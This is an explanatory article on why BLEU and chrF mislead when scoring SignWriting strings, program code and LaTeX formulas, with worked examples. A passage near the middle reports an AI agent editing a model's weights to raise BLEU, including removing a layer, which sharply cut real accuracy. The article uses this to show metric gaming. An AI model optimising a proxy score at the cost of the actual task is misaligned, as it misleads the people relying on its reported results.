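# How BLEU and chrF mislead on structured and non-text model outputs

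## What BLEU and chrF measure

BLEU and chrF are automatic scores for machine translation. Each compares a model's translation with a reference, a correct translation usually written by a person, and gives a number from 0 to 100 for how much the two strings share. Kishore Papineni and three colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002, and Maja Popović introduced chrF, the character n-gram F-score, in 2015. Both run in seconds and need no trained model, which helps explain why researchers also use them far outside translation. Papers report them for models that write program code or SignWriting, a script for sign languages that places symbols for hands, faces and movements at chosen points in a two-dimensional box. The metrics compare these outputs as strings of characters, though the outputs' meaning does not lie in the order of words. To interpret a BLEU score of 30 for such an output, a reader needs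 to know what BLEU measures and on what kinds of text researchers have checked it against human judgment.

BLEU counts short runs of tokens, and chrF counts short runs of characters. A token is one unit of the sequence being compared, usually a word in English prose and perhaps a symbol or a number in other material. An n-gram is a run of n neighbouring tokens or characters. The sentence "the nurse opened the door slowly" has six tokens, so it contains six unigrams (runs of one), five bigrams, four trigrams and three 4-grams.

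### BLEU

Suppose the reference is that sentence and the model wrote "the nurse opens the door slowly". For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU computes the n-gram precision pₙ, which is the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n words) that also occur in the reference. Five of the six words match, as do three of the five bigrams ("the nurse", "the door", "door slowly") and one of the four trigrams. None of the three 4-grams match, because each contains the wrong verb.

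BLEU also clips the counts, so a run earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, a model could write "the" six times and get perfect unigram precision. The reference has "the" twice, so the clipped precision of that output is 2/6.

The four precisions then go into a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, which one very low value pulls down much harder than it would an ordinary average. A brevity penalty, BP, completes the formula:

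BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

Here c is the number of tokens in the output and r the number in the reference. The penalty is needed because precision alone doesn't penalize omissions. Every n-gram in "The nurse opened the door" also appears in the reference, so all four precisions are 1. But the output has five tokens and the reference has six, so BP is e^(−0.2), or about 0.819, and the score is 81.9.

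The output with the wrong verb has no matching 4-grams, so its 4-gram precision is zero. BLEU takes a geometric mean of the precisions, so without smoothing the output scores zero, the same as an empty one. The usual fix is smoothing, in which the scoring program replaces the zero count with a small positive number. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares the various methods, and the choice matters a good deal for short outputs. SacreBLEU, the standard scoring program in translation research, by default counts half a match for the first n-gram length that has none, a quarter for the next, and so on. Half a match among three 4-grams makes p₄ equal to 1/6, and the sentence scores 38.0. SacreBLEU's "floor" option counts a tenth of a match instead, and the same sentence scores 25.4.

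The problem shrinks when BLEU is computed over a whole test set, as its inventors intended. Corpus-level BLEU gives one score for the set, whereas item-level BLEU scores each output separately. The corpus-level version sums the matched n-grams, total n-grams and lengths over all the sentences before dividing. If the two outputs above made up the entire test set, the pooled precisions would be 10/11, 7/9, 4/7 and 2/5, with 11 output tokens against 12 reference tokens. No match count is zero any more, so smoothing has no effect, and the score is 57.9. The mean of the two item-level scores is 59.9, so a corpus score is not an average of sentence scores. In SacreBLEU's documentation, an example from a real English–German test set has a system output of 62,880 tokens, slightly longer than the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1. The precisions are 54.4, 26.6, 14.9 and 8.7 per cent, and BLEU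 is 20.8.

### chrF

chrF swaps tokens for characters and adds recall. Precision is again the share of the output's n-grams that have a counterpart in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that turn up in the output. The program computes both for character runs of length 1 to 6, averages the six precisions into P and the six recalls into R, and combines them in an F-score:

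chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The weight β sets how much recall counts relative to precision, and the usual β = 2 makes recall count twice as much. By default, SacreBLEU removes spaces before computing chrF, which leaves 26 characters in "the nurse opens the door slowly" and 27 in the reference.

| Run length | Matches out of the output's runs | Matches out of the reference's runs |
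|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 of 26 | 25 of 27 |
| 2 | 23 of 25 | 23 of 26 |
| 3 | 21 of 24 | 21 of 25 |
| 4 | 19 of 23 | 19 of 24 |
| 5 | 17 of 22 | 17 of 23 |
| 6 | 15 of 21 | 15 of 22 |

P is 0.845, R is 0.811, and chrF is 81.7, more than twice the BLEU score of the same sentence. "Opens" and "opened" share their first four letters, so most character n-grams still match. Having no matches at one n-gram length would lower chrF only a little, because chrF uses an arithmetic mean across lengths. BLEU scores the output without "slowly" 44 points higher than the one with the wrong verb, but chrF scores it two points lower, at 79.3, because the missing word reduces recall.

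*CHRF++* (Popović, 2017) compares chrF at β = 1, 2 and 3 with human ratings of individual sentences. The mean correlation was 0.562 for β = 1 and 0.574 for both 2 and 3. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none. Popović kept β = 2 because too much weight on recall can cause other problems, and another team had found that β = 3 led its system to write sentences that were too long.

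The same paper introduced chrF++, which adds word unigrams and bigrams to the six character n-gram lengths and averages all eight. Popović worried that plain chrF might be too generous to poor translations, while an F-score over word n-grams up to length 4 was too harsh on good ones. Adding the short word n-grams raised the mean correlation slightly, from 0.574 to 0.585. For the nurse sentence, chrF++ gives 79.2. For the English–German output that gets 20.8 BLEU, SacreBLEU reports a chrF of 52.0 and a chrF++ of 49.0. The three metrics have different scales, so a chrF of 50 beside a BLEU of 20 is not a sign of a better system.

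### What the scores were checked against

Neither formula refers to meaning. The case for using them is that their scores rise and fall roughly as human judgements do on translated prose, mainly from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, where teams submit systems and people rate the results. From 2008 to 2016 the official human judgement at WMT was a ranking, in which annotators said which of several translations was better, and WMT added absolute quality scores in 2016. Popović's experiments used those absolute scores for WMT's 2015 and 2016 outputs, in only two target languages, English and Russian. Even on this prose, word 4-grams, the longest sequences BLEU counts, had the lowest correlation with the ratings of any BLEU n-gram taken alone, at 0.414, compared with 0.537 for word unigrams and 0.579 for character trigrams and 4-grams.

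BLEU has been checked far more than chrF. Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at Aberdeen, collected the evidence in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018). A structured review, a method from clinical medicine, fixes its search terms and inclusion criteria beforehand so that the reviewer cannot pick favourite studies. In June 2017, Reiter searched the titles in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers, and added every paper reporting WMT's evaluations of metrics. He included studies that gave a correlation between standard BLEU and a human evaluation over at least five systems or five texts. That left 34 papers with 284 correlations.

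To judge whether a correlation was high enough, Reiter treated BLEU as doctors treat a surrogate endpoint, a quantity such as viral load that stands in for what matters to the patient. He borrowed bands from the German institute that assesses medical treatments. A correlation is High at 0.85 or above, Medium from 0.70 to 0.85, and Low from 0 to 0.70, and the institute accepts a surrogate only in the two upper bands. BLEU reached those bands mostly in comparisons of whole translation systems. The correlations were poor for single translated texts. For natural language generation, where a program writes text from data or some other input, they were poor for both systems and texts. Reiter found only six correlations for other kinds of language technology, and five of them were Low.

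BLEU's agreement with human judgment varies widely even in machine translation, the task it was designed for. Ten WMT papers from 2007 to 2016 report how well BLEU correlated with human rankings of news translation between German and English. Into English, the correlation ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013. Into German, it was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. Because the correlation can change this much between years of the same competition, a high value in one setting is weak evidence that BLEU will agree with human judgment in another. Only one paper in the review compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people did a task using the output, and every correlation in it was Low or Negative.

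Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU for its original purpose, helping developers of translation systems to "weed out bad ideas from good ideas". It does not support using BLEU to evaluate other language systems or individual texts, or as a paper's main evidence that one method beats another. Written signs and program code are therefore outside the supported use, and scoring a single generated sign also means scoring an individual text. The review does not show that BLEU fails on such material, because there were almost no studies of it to review. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) found that papers on code generation reported BLEU although nobody had validated it for that task. The closest study it could cite, on translating programs from one programming language to another, had found a correlation of 0.583, which falls in Reiter's Low band.

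Translation research has since partly moved from BLEU and chrF to learned metrics such as COMET, which developers train on human ratings, and more recently to large language models that grade translations. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Japanese and English, reports that the organisers of WMT's 2022 metrics task recommended moving away from overlap metrics, but that BLEU and chrF "remain widely used".

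WMT's 2025 evaluation produced a result that its organisers called surprising. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports how often each metric ordered competing translations as human raters did, averaged over 14 language pairs. On single segments, chrF scored 0.554, just behind the leader at 0.558, YiSi-1, which compares words by their representations in a language model. BLEU scored 0.543 and the language model GPT-4.1 only 0.489. When the metrics ranked whole systems instead, GPT-4.1 scored 0.849, ahead of chrF at 0.789 and BLEU at 0.770.

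The segment-level ranking needs careful interpretation. A control metric that saw only the translation, with neither source nor reference, scored 0.494, close to chrF's score. The annotators rated only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most, and the organisers measured that difference with chrF, which may have favoured it in the ranking. Lavie and colleagues suggest texts chosen for their difficulty, longer segments and a wider spread of languages as possible reasons for the ranking, but do not reach a conclusion.

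Other recent evidence is less favorable to chrF. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) collected native speakers' ratings in five languages. A language-model judge correlated with them at 0.80 on average, while the correlations for COMET and chrF++ were between 0.27 and 0.62. However, *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) keeps chrF in its set of metrics and cites the WMT25 result. The human ratings behind these comparisons are not fully reliable either. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement among human annotators varies substantially with the annotation scheme, the languages and the type of text. Overall, the evidence suggests that chrF is still a respectable low-compute metric for translated prose and that BLEU is somewhat worse.

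### Structures written as strings

A structured output is one whose meaning depends on a formal arrangement, such as a tree, graph, grid or layout, and not only on word order. Storing it as text requires linearising it, or writing it as a single string. This involves choosing the order of the parts and which extra characters will record how they fit together. An n-gram metric then compares sequences of adjacent words or characters in the string, which may not be adjacent in the structure.

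The text of a program represents a syntax tree, in which loops contain statements and statements contain expressions. The LaTeX formula `\frac{a+b}{c}` also represents a tree. Its root is a fraction, whose children are the sum `a+b` and the letter `c`, and the braces separate the numerator from the denominator. A graph, such as a set of facts linking people to their employers, becomes a string when a program lists its links in sequence, although the links have no inherent order.

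SignWriting makes the step from page to string in an especially visible way. On the page, a written sign is a cluster of symbols. Formal SignWriting, or FSW, is a plain-text code for such clusters, and Slevinski (2025), in *Formal SignWriting*, sets out its grammar. One sign in FSW looks like this:

`M518x529S14c20481x471S27106503x489`

| Characters | What they record |
|---|---|
| `M` | Marker that opens the sign's box, here in the middle lane of a vertical column |
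| `518x529` | Maximum coordinate: the bottom-right corner of the tightest box around all the symbols |
| `S14c` | Base shape of the first symbol, a hand |
| `2` | Fill, which for a hand shows how the palm faces |
| `0` | Rotation |
| `481x471` | x and y of the hand symbol's top-left corner |
| `S271` | Base shape of the second symbol, a movement |
| `0` | Fill |
| `6` | Rotation |
| `503x489` | x and y of the movement symbol's top-left corner |

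The base shape is a three-digit hexadecimal number whose range gives the type of symbol: 100 to 204 are hands, 205 to 2f6 movements, and 2ff to 36c heads and faces. There are six fills and sixteen rotations. Coordinates run from 250 to 749, x from left to right and y from top to bottom, and the grammar centres every sign on 500,500. In a sign with a head, the position of the head determines the centre. This sign has neither head nor trunk, so its centre is that of the whole box. The midpoint of 481 and 518 is 499.5, and the midpoint of 471 and 529 is 500. Adding a third symbol at the edge of this sign would move the centre, so the coordinates of the hand and the movement would change too, even though their positions relative to each other stay the same.

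The order of the symbols in the string only determines how they overlap, with later symbols drawn on top of earlier ones. A writer could put the movement before the hand, and a reader would see the same sign. FSW can record order in time with an optional prefix that starts with `A` and lists symbols without coordinates. This prefix is used for sorting, as in a dictionary, and the string above omits it.

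## Testing what a score responds to

Before trusting a metric on a new kind of output, a researcher can make small changes to a correct output, choosing changes whose effect on the meaning is clear, and score each changed copy against the original. A useful metric gives high scores to harmless changes and low scores to harmful ones. The test needs one reference and a person who can read the notation, and the scores for a short string can be calculated by hand.

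The sign `M518x529S14c20481x471S27106503x489` suits this test well. It means "Hello", and it opens the "Hello world." example in Jiang, Moryossef and colleagues (2022), *Machine Translation between Spoken Languages and Signed Languages Represented in SignWriting*, which describes the first translation systems to use SignWriting. Split into seven tokens, the sign is:

`M  S14c20  481  471  S27106  503  489`

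The list leaves out the corner of the box, 518x529, because a program can work it out from the symbols. Seven tokens contain seven unigrams, six bigrams, five trigrams and four 4-grams. Each edit in the table changes only what the first column lists. Real software would also recentre the sign after the 200-unit move, which would shift every symbol.

| Change to the sign | Matching 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-grams | BLEU |
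|---|---|---|
| Hand 1 unit to the right (481 to 482) | 6/7, 4/6, 2/5, 1/4 | 48.9 |
| Hand 200 units to the right (481 to 681) | 6/7, 4/6, 2/5, 1/4 | 48.9 |
| Movement 1 unit down (489 to 490) | 6/7, 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 | 80.9 |
| A wrong handshape in place of `S14c20` | 6/7, 4/6, 3/5, 2/4 | 64.3 |
| The same two symbols, listed in the other order | 7/7, 4/6, 2/5, 0/4 | 0, or 42.7 with smoothing |

In the first row, the new token 482 occurs in two of the six bigrams, three of the five trigrams and three of the four 4-grams, so those n-grams no longer match the reference. The product of the four precisions is 2/35, and its fourth root is 0.489. The output has as many tokens as the reference, so there is no brevity penalty.

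The scores are close to useless for ranking signs. The copy with the wrong hand scores higher than the copy with the right hand one unit off. The last copy, which usually looks the same as the original on the page, scores lowest.

### Coordinates

BLEU counts two tokens as a match only if they are identical, so if the reference coordinate is 481, 482 is as wrong as 681. Sutton SignWriting's *FSW Module*, the documentation of a library that draws signs, gives the width of "Hello" as 37 units. An error of one unit is less than 3 per cent of that width, while an error of 200 units is more than five times the width. Jiang and colleagues point out that the same symbols in a different arrangement can mean something else, so the larger error may destroy the sign. In *signwriting-evaluation*, the paper behind a toolkit of SignWriting metrics, Moryossef, Zilberman and Langer (2024) list it as a weakness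 of BLEU that a shift still produces a mismatch when it hardly changes the picture.

With this tokenisation, coordinates also outnumber all other tokens, making up eight of the 13 in a sign of four symbols. BLEU on full FSW strings therefore mostly measures how many coordinates a model got exactly right, and small errors lower the score sharply. If the hand in "Hello" moves one unit right and one unit down, the score is 30.7 with SacreBLEU's default smoothing, and if all four coordinates are one unit too large, it is 14.5. Without smoothing, both scores are zero.

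The centring rules in Slevinski's specification can cause this kind of error across the whole string. Suppose a sign has a head, a hand and a movement, listed in that order, which makes ten tokens. A model that leaves out the head and copies the rest exactly scores 54.8, with most of the loss due to the brevity penalty. But if a program then centres the shorter sign by the rules, it uses the box around the two remaining symbols instead of the head, which can change every coordinate of the hand and movement. Their positions relative to each other are still correct, but only `M` and the two symbol codes now match the reference, and the smoothed score falls to 5.6.

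Jiang and colleagues scored symbols and coordinates separately. They computed BLEU and chrF++ on the symbols alone, and for the coordinates they used the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and reference numbers. This error reflects how far a symbol is misplaced. For the two symbols in "Hello", moving the hand one unit gives an error of 0.5 in x, and moving it 200 units gives an error of 100.

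The error's weakness is that it pairs numbers by order, first with first and second with second. If a model lists the movement before the hand, with every coordinate correct, the error is 22 in x and 18 in y. If it leaves out the movement, the program fills the gap with a zero, and the error in x is 251.5, more than six times the width of the sign. Jiang and colleagues called the measure "possibly flawed" for this reason. Their models that predicted positions had average errors of about 46 to 48 in x and 52 to 58 in y, but those averages don't separate the error due to misplaced symbols from the error due to comparing the wrong pairs.

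### Where the edit falls

The wrong handshape scores 64.3 and the one-unit shift 48.9 because of where the two tokens stand in the list. A token near either end belongs to fewer n-grams than a token in the middle, so changing it breaks fewer matches. What the token stands for plays no part. Replacing any one token with something that does not occur in the reference gives these scores:

| Token replaced | BLEU | What it records |
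|---|---|---|
| 1st | 80.9 | Marker that opens the sign |
| 2nd | 64.3 | Hand symbol |
| 3rd | 48.9 | Hand, x |
| 4th | 0, or 41.1 with smoothing | Hand, y |
| 5th | 48.9 | Movement symbol |
| 6th | 64.3 | Movement, x |
| 7th | 80.9 | Movement, y |

The fourth token belongs to all four 4-grams, so moving the hand one unit down instead of one unit right leaves no 4-gram intact and gives a score of zero. A wrong movement symbol lowers the score more than a wrong hand symbol, but the reverse would be true if the writer had listed the movement first. Prose has the same edge effect, but it matters less there because an error in a 25-word sentence lowers the score equally at all but the first three and last three positions, and a corpus-level score pools many sentences. A single sign has so few tokens that the effect can decide the ranking.

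Finer tokens change the scores but don't fix the problem. The tokeniser in Amit Moryossef's Python package *SignWriting* splits each symbol into base shape, fill and rotation, which gives "Hello" 11 tokens without the box corner. The one-unit and 200-unit shifts then both score 70.2, and the wrong hand, which has a different base shape, still scores higher at 80.7.

Splitting the symbol does give partial credit for a near miss, which whole-symbol tokens cannot. `S14c10` is the same handshape as `S14c20` with the palm facing another way, but with seven whole-symbol tokens, writing it in place of `S14c20` lowers the score exactly as much as writing an unrelated hand, a movement arrow or a mouth. BLEU treats words the same way. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) gives the example of a system's translation containing "when"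 and "taken", neither of which occurs in any of its four references. BLEU would give the same score if the system had written "black" and "helicopters" instead.

One wrong symbol can change a sign's meaning. *Review of: "signwriting-evaluation"* (Shterionov, 2025) gives an example from the sign language of the Netherlands, where the signs for "person" and "week" differ only in what the mouth does. If the only wrong token in a ten-token sign is a facial symbol in second place, and the coordinates don't change, BLEU is 78.3, far above the 48.9 for moving the hand in "Hello" by one unit.

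### Order

Listing the movement before the hand gives:

`M  S27106  503  489  S14c20  481  471`

Every token matches, as do the bigrams and trigrams inside each symbol's group. No 4-gram matches, because each group has only three tokens and its neighbours have changed. BLEU without smoothing is therefore zero. SacreBLEU's default smoothing sets the 4-gram precision to 1/8 and gives 42.7, and its "floor" option gives 28.6. NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, offers several smoothing methods, including SacreBLEU's default halving rule, and can also leave the score unsmoothed. Two papers can thus report 0 and 42.7 for the same sign, and neither score reflects an error, since the order of symbols in FSW matters only where they overlap.

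Although BLEU can punish a harmless reordering severely, it lets many harmful ones through. Callison-Burch and colleagues counted how many. BLEU takes account of order only through the longer n-grams, so wherever two neighbouring words in an output fail to match a bigram in the reference, no match spans the gap. A scrambler can cut the sentence at every such gap and rearrange the pieces without losing a match. An output with k tokens and b matching bigrams falls into k − b pieces, which gives (k − b)! possible orders. (A few of them may create new matches and score higher.)

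Callison-Burch and colleagues use an 18-token translation of a news sentence with ten bigrams that match the reference. Cutting it at every bigram that doesn't match leaves eight pieces, which can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders. One of them begins "which will he was , when taken Appeared calm" and gets the same BLEU score as the original. Some outputs of a system in the 2005 NIST evaluation, a US government-run comparison of translation systems, had more than 10⁷³ orders. Translations closer to their reference have fewer orders because they are cut into fewer pieces. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation, since human readers would not judge all these versions equally good.

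The same calculation works on the sign with the hand moved one unit. It has four matching bigrams out of six, so it falls into three pieces, `M S14c20`, `482` and `471 S27106 503 489`. One of the six orders is:

`482  471  S27106  503  489  M  S14c20`

This also scores 48.9. It begins with a loose coordinate and gives the hand no position, so it isn't a sign, and software that draws FSW could not draw it. BLEU scores it the same as a copy of "Hello" that few readers could tell from the original, and higher than a correct copy with its symbols in the other order.

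A score that ignores token order can miss real errors. *TriGeoBench* (2026), a benchmark of geometry figures and the code that draws them in TikZ, a drawing language for LaTeX documents, reports sentence-level BLEU alongside token F1, which combines the precision and recall of single tokens. The benchmark's description recommends token F1 as less sensitive to local differences in order, which is useful when two programs draw similar figures from differently written code. Token F1 is 100 for the reordered "Hello". But if the model swaps the coordinates of the hand and the movement, so that the two symbols change places on the page, token F1 is still 100 because the output has the same seven tokens. BLEU is low for that error, at 23.6 with smoothing.

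Moryossef and colleagues looked for the effect of these weaknesses in real data. They took several written forms of "Hello" and used each metric to retrieve the ten most similar signs from SignBank, a collection of about 230,000 single signs. BLEU often missed the closest ones, which they attribute to its sensitivity to symbol order and its reliance on exact matches. This evidence is qualitative. They inspected the retrieved signs themselves, and Shterionov objects in a review that they never defined closeness. The evidence agrees with the worked edits, though, which don't require judging which signs are similar.

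### Meaning carried by structure

In a program or a formula, one token can reverse the meaning of everything around it, while another can change freely. Suppose a line of code has L tokens, all different, and an output gets one of them wrong, with at least three tokens on either side of it. The wrong token belongs to n of the n-grams of each length n, and the line has L − n + 1 of them. The precisions are therefore:

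pₙ = (L − 2n + 1) / (L − n + 1)

When one token near the middle of a 20-token line differs from the reference, the 1-gram to 4-gram precisions are 19/20, 17/19, 15/18 and 13/17, and BLEU is 85.8. The score depends on the length of the line, not on which token changed. The line scores 85.8 if the model writes `count` where the reference has `total`, which doesn't change what the program does as long as the model uses the new name consistently. It also scores 85.8 if the model writes `>` for `<`, which reverses the comparison and makes the program wrong.

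The product of the four fractions simplifies to (L − 5)(L − 7) / (L(L − 2)). Its fourth root is 0.658 for 10 tokens, 0.948 for 50 and 0.974 for 100, so the same bug lowers the score by 34 points in a 10-token line and by less than three in a 100-token one. Real code repeats brackets, commas and names, which changes these figures slightly. *HyperEdit* (2025), a paper on models that edit text according to instructions, notes that most tokens in an edited text are unchanged, so a model can get the edit wrong and still score well. The paper therefore computes BLEU only on the parts that the edit should change.

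A harmless change can easily lower BLEU more than a bug does. If the variable occurs twice in the 20-token line, far enough apart that no 4-gram contains both occurrences, renaming it breaks twice as many n-grams as reversing the comparison, which changes only one token. BLEU falls to 70.8 for the rename, while the reversed comparison still scores 85.8.

*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found a similar pattern in real repairs. The study measured how much of a program a model changes when it fixes a bug inserted by the researchers. It compared a token-level edit distance, which counts the tokens a model inserts, deletes or replaces, with a measure based on CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU that also looks at syntax. In two cases where the measures disagreed strongly, both models fixed the bug. OpenAI's o4-mini made the smaller patch by token count but renamed some nearby variables, while GPT-4.1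 rewrote whole statements. The CodeBLEU measure rated the rewrite as the smaller change because it left long runs of the original code intact, whereas the scattered renames broke up many runs. The researchers picked these cases because the measures disagreed, so the cases show that the problem occurs but give little evidence of how often.

Code can also score well without doing any part of the task. Evtikhiev and colleagues give an example from CoNaLa, a dataset of programming questions from Stack Overflow with short Python answers. The task is to join the strings in the list `['a', 'b', 'c']`. A baseline model answered `set(['a','b','b'])`, which builds a set from the wrong list and joins nothing. This answer has a BLEU score of 48.09.

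The score comes from the punctuation. If every bracket, comma and quotation mark is a token, the answer has 16 tokens. The reference has 23, because it joins the strings with an empty string written with six quotation marks. The matches are 14 of 16 unigrams, 12 of 15 bigrams, 10 of 14 trigrams and 8 of 13 4-grams, almost all of them inside the list. The geometric mean of the precisions is 0.745, and a brevity penalty of 0.646 brings it down to 0.4809. Any Python answer that includes a list of strings must contain most of these matching sequences, while `join`, the only word that performs the operation, is one of the reference's 23 tokens.

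Evtikhiev and colleagues also use the example to question average scores. They imagine two models. One gives answers that all score 50 and are about as good as the `set` answer, and the other scores 100 on half its answers and 0 on the rest. Their average BLEU scores are similar, but the first model may never solve a task, while the second solves half of them. They also note that swapping two groups of tokens often leaves a sentence understandable but often makes code invalid, so the n-gram matches that remain after a swap are weaker evidence of quality in code.

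Formulas also have the opposite problem, because a correct answer can match its reference poorly. In LaTeX, `x^2` and `x^{2}` print the same thing. Suppose the reference is `3x^{2}+5x^{3}+C` and each number, letter and symbol is a token. The same formula without braces, `3x^2+5x^3+C`, has 11 tokens to the reference's 15. Every unigram matches, but the reference's braces interrupt most of the longer n-grams, and the BLEU score is 27.6. The wrong formula `3x^{2}+7x^{3}+C`, which keeps the braces, scores 80.0.

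Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026), in *Scalpel and Brush*, compared BLEU with correctness for a small mathematical language model that solves differential equations. They checked each solution by substituting it back into the equation, so notation didn't affect the check. On one set of 50 equations with polynomial right-hand sides, the model got 92 per cent right, but its mean BLEU was only 36.3. On 50 second-order equations, it got 88 per cent right with a mean BLEU of 46.1. The software that printed the references always put subscripts and superscripts in braces, and the model usually didn't.

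An AI agent then tried to raise BLEU by editing the model's weights. In one run it changed 3,072 of the model's 1.54 billion weights, all in the rows for two tokens, and BLEU on the polynomial equations rose from 36.3 to 88.6. After the edit, 28 of the 50 answers matched the reference character for character. Accuracy on those equations rose from 92 to 100 per cent, or four more problems solved. On the second-order equations, accuracy fell from 88 to 84 per cent while BLEU rose by 11 points. Random edits of a similar size moved BLEU by less than one point.

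In another experiment, the agent removed one of the model's 28 layers and then adjusted other weights to fit the reference answers. BLEU on the polynomial equations rose by 46 points, while the share of correct answers dropped from 92 to 60 per cent. The model no longer solved any of the second-order equations. Anyone who saw only the polynomial BLEU score would have picked this version over the original.

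### What changes with chrF

chrF gives partial credit to a token that is partly right, and Moryossef and colleagues apply it directly to FSW strings. On the full 34-character string for "Hello", including the box corner, the edits give:

| Change to the sign | chrF |
|---|---|
| Hand 1 unit to the right (481 to 482) | 88.6 |
| Hand 200 units to the right (481 to 681) | 88.6 |
| Different hand, base shape `14d` for `14c` | 88.6 |
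| The same two symbols, listed in the other order | 88.4 |
| Movement 1 unit up (489 to 488) | 96.8 |

With chrF, the harmless reordering no longer scores zero, because long stretches of characters survive inside each symbol's group, and an almost perfect sign can't score zero either. But the large shift still scores the same as the tiny one, and the reordered sign, which has no error, scores slightly lower than the sign with a different hand. An edit at the end of the string still lowers the score less than one in the middle. chrF makes all the penalties smaller but does little to rank them correctly.

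Partial credit for numbers depends on how many digits they share, not on how close their values are. Going from 499 to 500 changes all three digits for a difference of one unit, while going from 400 to 499 changes only two for a difference of 99. If these were errors in the hand's x coordinate in a string of the same length, the one-unit error would score 82.2 and the 99-unit error 85.4. Symbol codes have the same problem: the base shapes `14f` and `150` are neighbours in the hexadecimal numbering but share only their first character, while `14f` and `10f` share two characters but are 64 places apart.

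FSW strings are also built from a small set of characters, mostly digits, so unrelated signs overlap by chance. When Moryossef and colleagues scored random pairs from a sample of 1,000 signs, BLEU was near zero for most pairs, whereas chrF scores spread over a wider range. In their search for forms of "Hello", chrF did slightly worse than BLEU. The toolkit's documentation, *SignWriting Evaluation*, still includes both metrics but states that every metric in its comparison either ranks a wrong sign first or puts a better match further down the list.

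In code, chrF penalizes a change according to its length. The reference `if age < limit: return total` has 23 characters without spaces. Reversing the comparison changes one of them and scores 82.1. Renaming `age` to `years`, which is harmless if the rest of the program uses the new name, scores 77.6. BLEU ranks these two changes correctly, with 64.3 for the new name and 48.9 for the reversed comparison, but only because `age` is the second of the line's seven tokens and `<` is the third. Renaming `limit`, the fourth token, gives a BLEU score of zero.

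## Choosing tokens and a standard form

The easiest fix is to keep the BLEU and chrF formulas and change the strings they compare. A researcher can redefine the tokens, score different kinds of information separately, or rewrite the output and the reference in one standard form before comparing them. Any of these can change a score by more than the difference between two competing models' scores.

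### What counts as a token

Even in prose, the way a program splits text into tokens changes BLEU. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, repeatedly scored one system's translations in 12 language directions from the 2017 WMT evaluation, changing only the preprocessing. The scores for identical translations differed by about 1 point on average and by up to 1.8. For German to English, a popular tokeniser gave 31.2 and WMT's own scoring script gave 33.0. The same switch lowered the English to Russian score from 33.3 to 32.0, so no fixed correction converts one kind of BLEU into the other.

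Other settings affect the score more. Some translation systems replace rare words with a placeholder. If a researcher accidentally does the same to the reference, the placeholders match one another, and the English–Finnish score rises from 22.2 to 25.4. Adding a second reference translation raises the same score from 22.04 to 25.25.

Post blamed most of the variation on researchers who tokenise the reference themselves. He checked seven influential papers and could not tell which settings four of them had used to compute BLEU. His remedy was SacreBLEU, which takes untokenised text, applies its own tokeniser and prints a line recording the settings, including tokeniser, smoothing, letter case and number of references. Post's *A Call for Clarity* asks authors to publish these settings, but according to *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers,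 authors often leave the line out.

Post's remedy works because the text being scored is prose. SacreBLEU's default tokeniser splits off punctuation and leaves runs of letters and digits whole. An FSW sign contains no punctuation, so the whole sign becomes a single token, which matches only if every part of it is correct. The table shows how the choice of tokens changes BLEU for three altered copies of "Hello".

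| How the sign is split | Tokens | Hand 1 unit off | Hand 200 units off | Wrong hand (`14d` for `14c`) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SacreBLEU's default | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole symbols and coordinates | 7 | 48.9 | 48.9 | 64.3 |
| Symbols split into shape, fill and rotation | 11 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 80.7 |
| Single characters | 34 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 |

Depending on the tokenisation, the same one-unit error scores anywhere from 0 to 92.1, and all four tokenisations give it the same score as the 200-unit error. A BLEU score for FSW therefore means little unless the paper describes the tokens. Researchers who supply their own tokens have to switch off SacreBLEU's tokeniser, which brings back the problem Post described. Publishing the splitting code with the score solves this.

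The tokenisers of general language models split LaTeX commands such as `\sqrt` into pieces, because they learn their vocabulary from mostly ordinary text, where these commands are rare. GPT-2's tokeniser splits `\sqrt` into a backslash, `sq` and `rt`, and T5's splits it into a backslash and four single letters. With T5's tokeniser, one correct `\sqrt` contributes five matching unigrams, four bigrams, three trigrams and two 4-grams, while a correct `+` contributes one unigram. A wrong command still earns some credit, because every command starts with a backslash.

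The choice of BLEU program can reverse a conclusion. In *MathBridge*, Jung, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 23 million formulas paired with spoken English versions and used it to train language models to write LaTeX. For one of the models, BART-base, training lowered BLEU from 0.29 to 0.26 (on a scale of 0 to 1) but raised SacreBLEU's version from 31.3 to 38.7. Both programs scored the same outputs, so the disagreement must come from tokenisation or some other setting.

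#### TeXBLEU

A metric designed for LaTeX, TeXBLEU, starts from the tokeniser. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *TeXBLEU*, trained one on about 172,000 LaTeX files of scientific papers from 2023. They used byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces, so common commands end up as single tokens. The metric then works as follows:

1. It puts spaces in the same places in both formulas, so that spacing does not affect the score.
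2. It splits both formulas with the LaTeX tokeniser.
3. It looks up two sets of numbers for each token. The embedding, *e*, comes from a GPT-2 model trained further on the LaTeX files, and tokens with similar uses have similar embeddings. The position encoding, *p*, depends on the token's place in the string.
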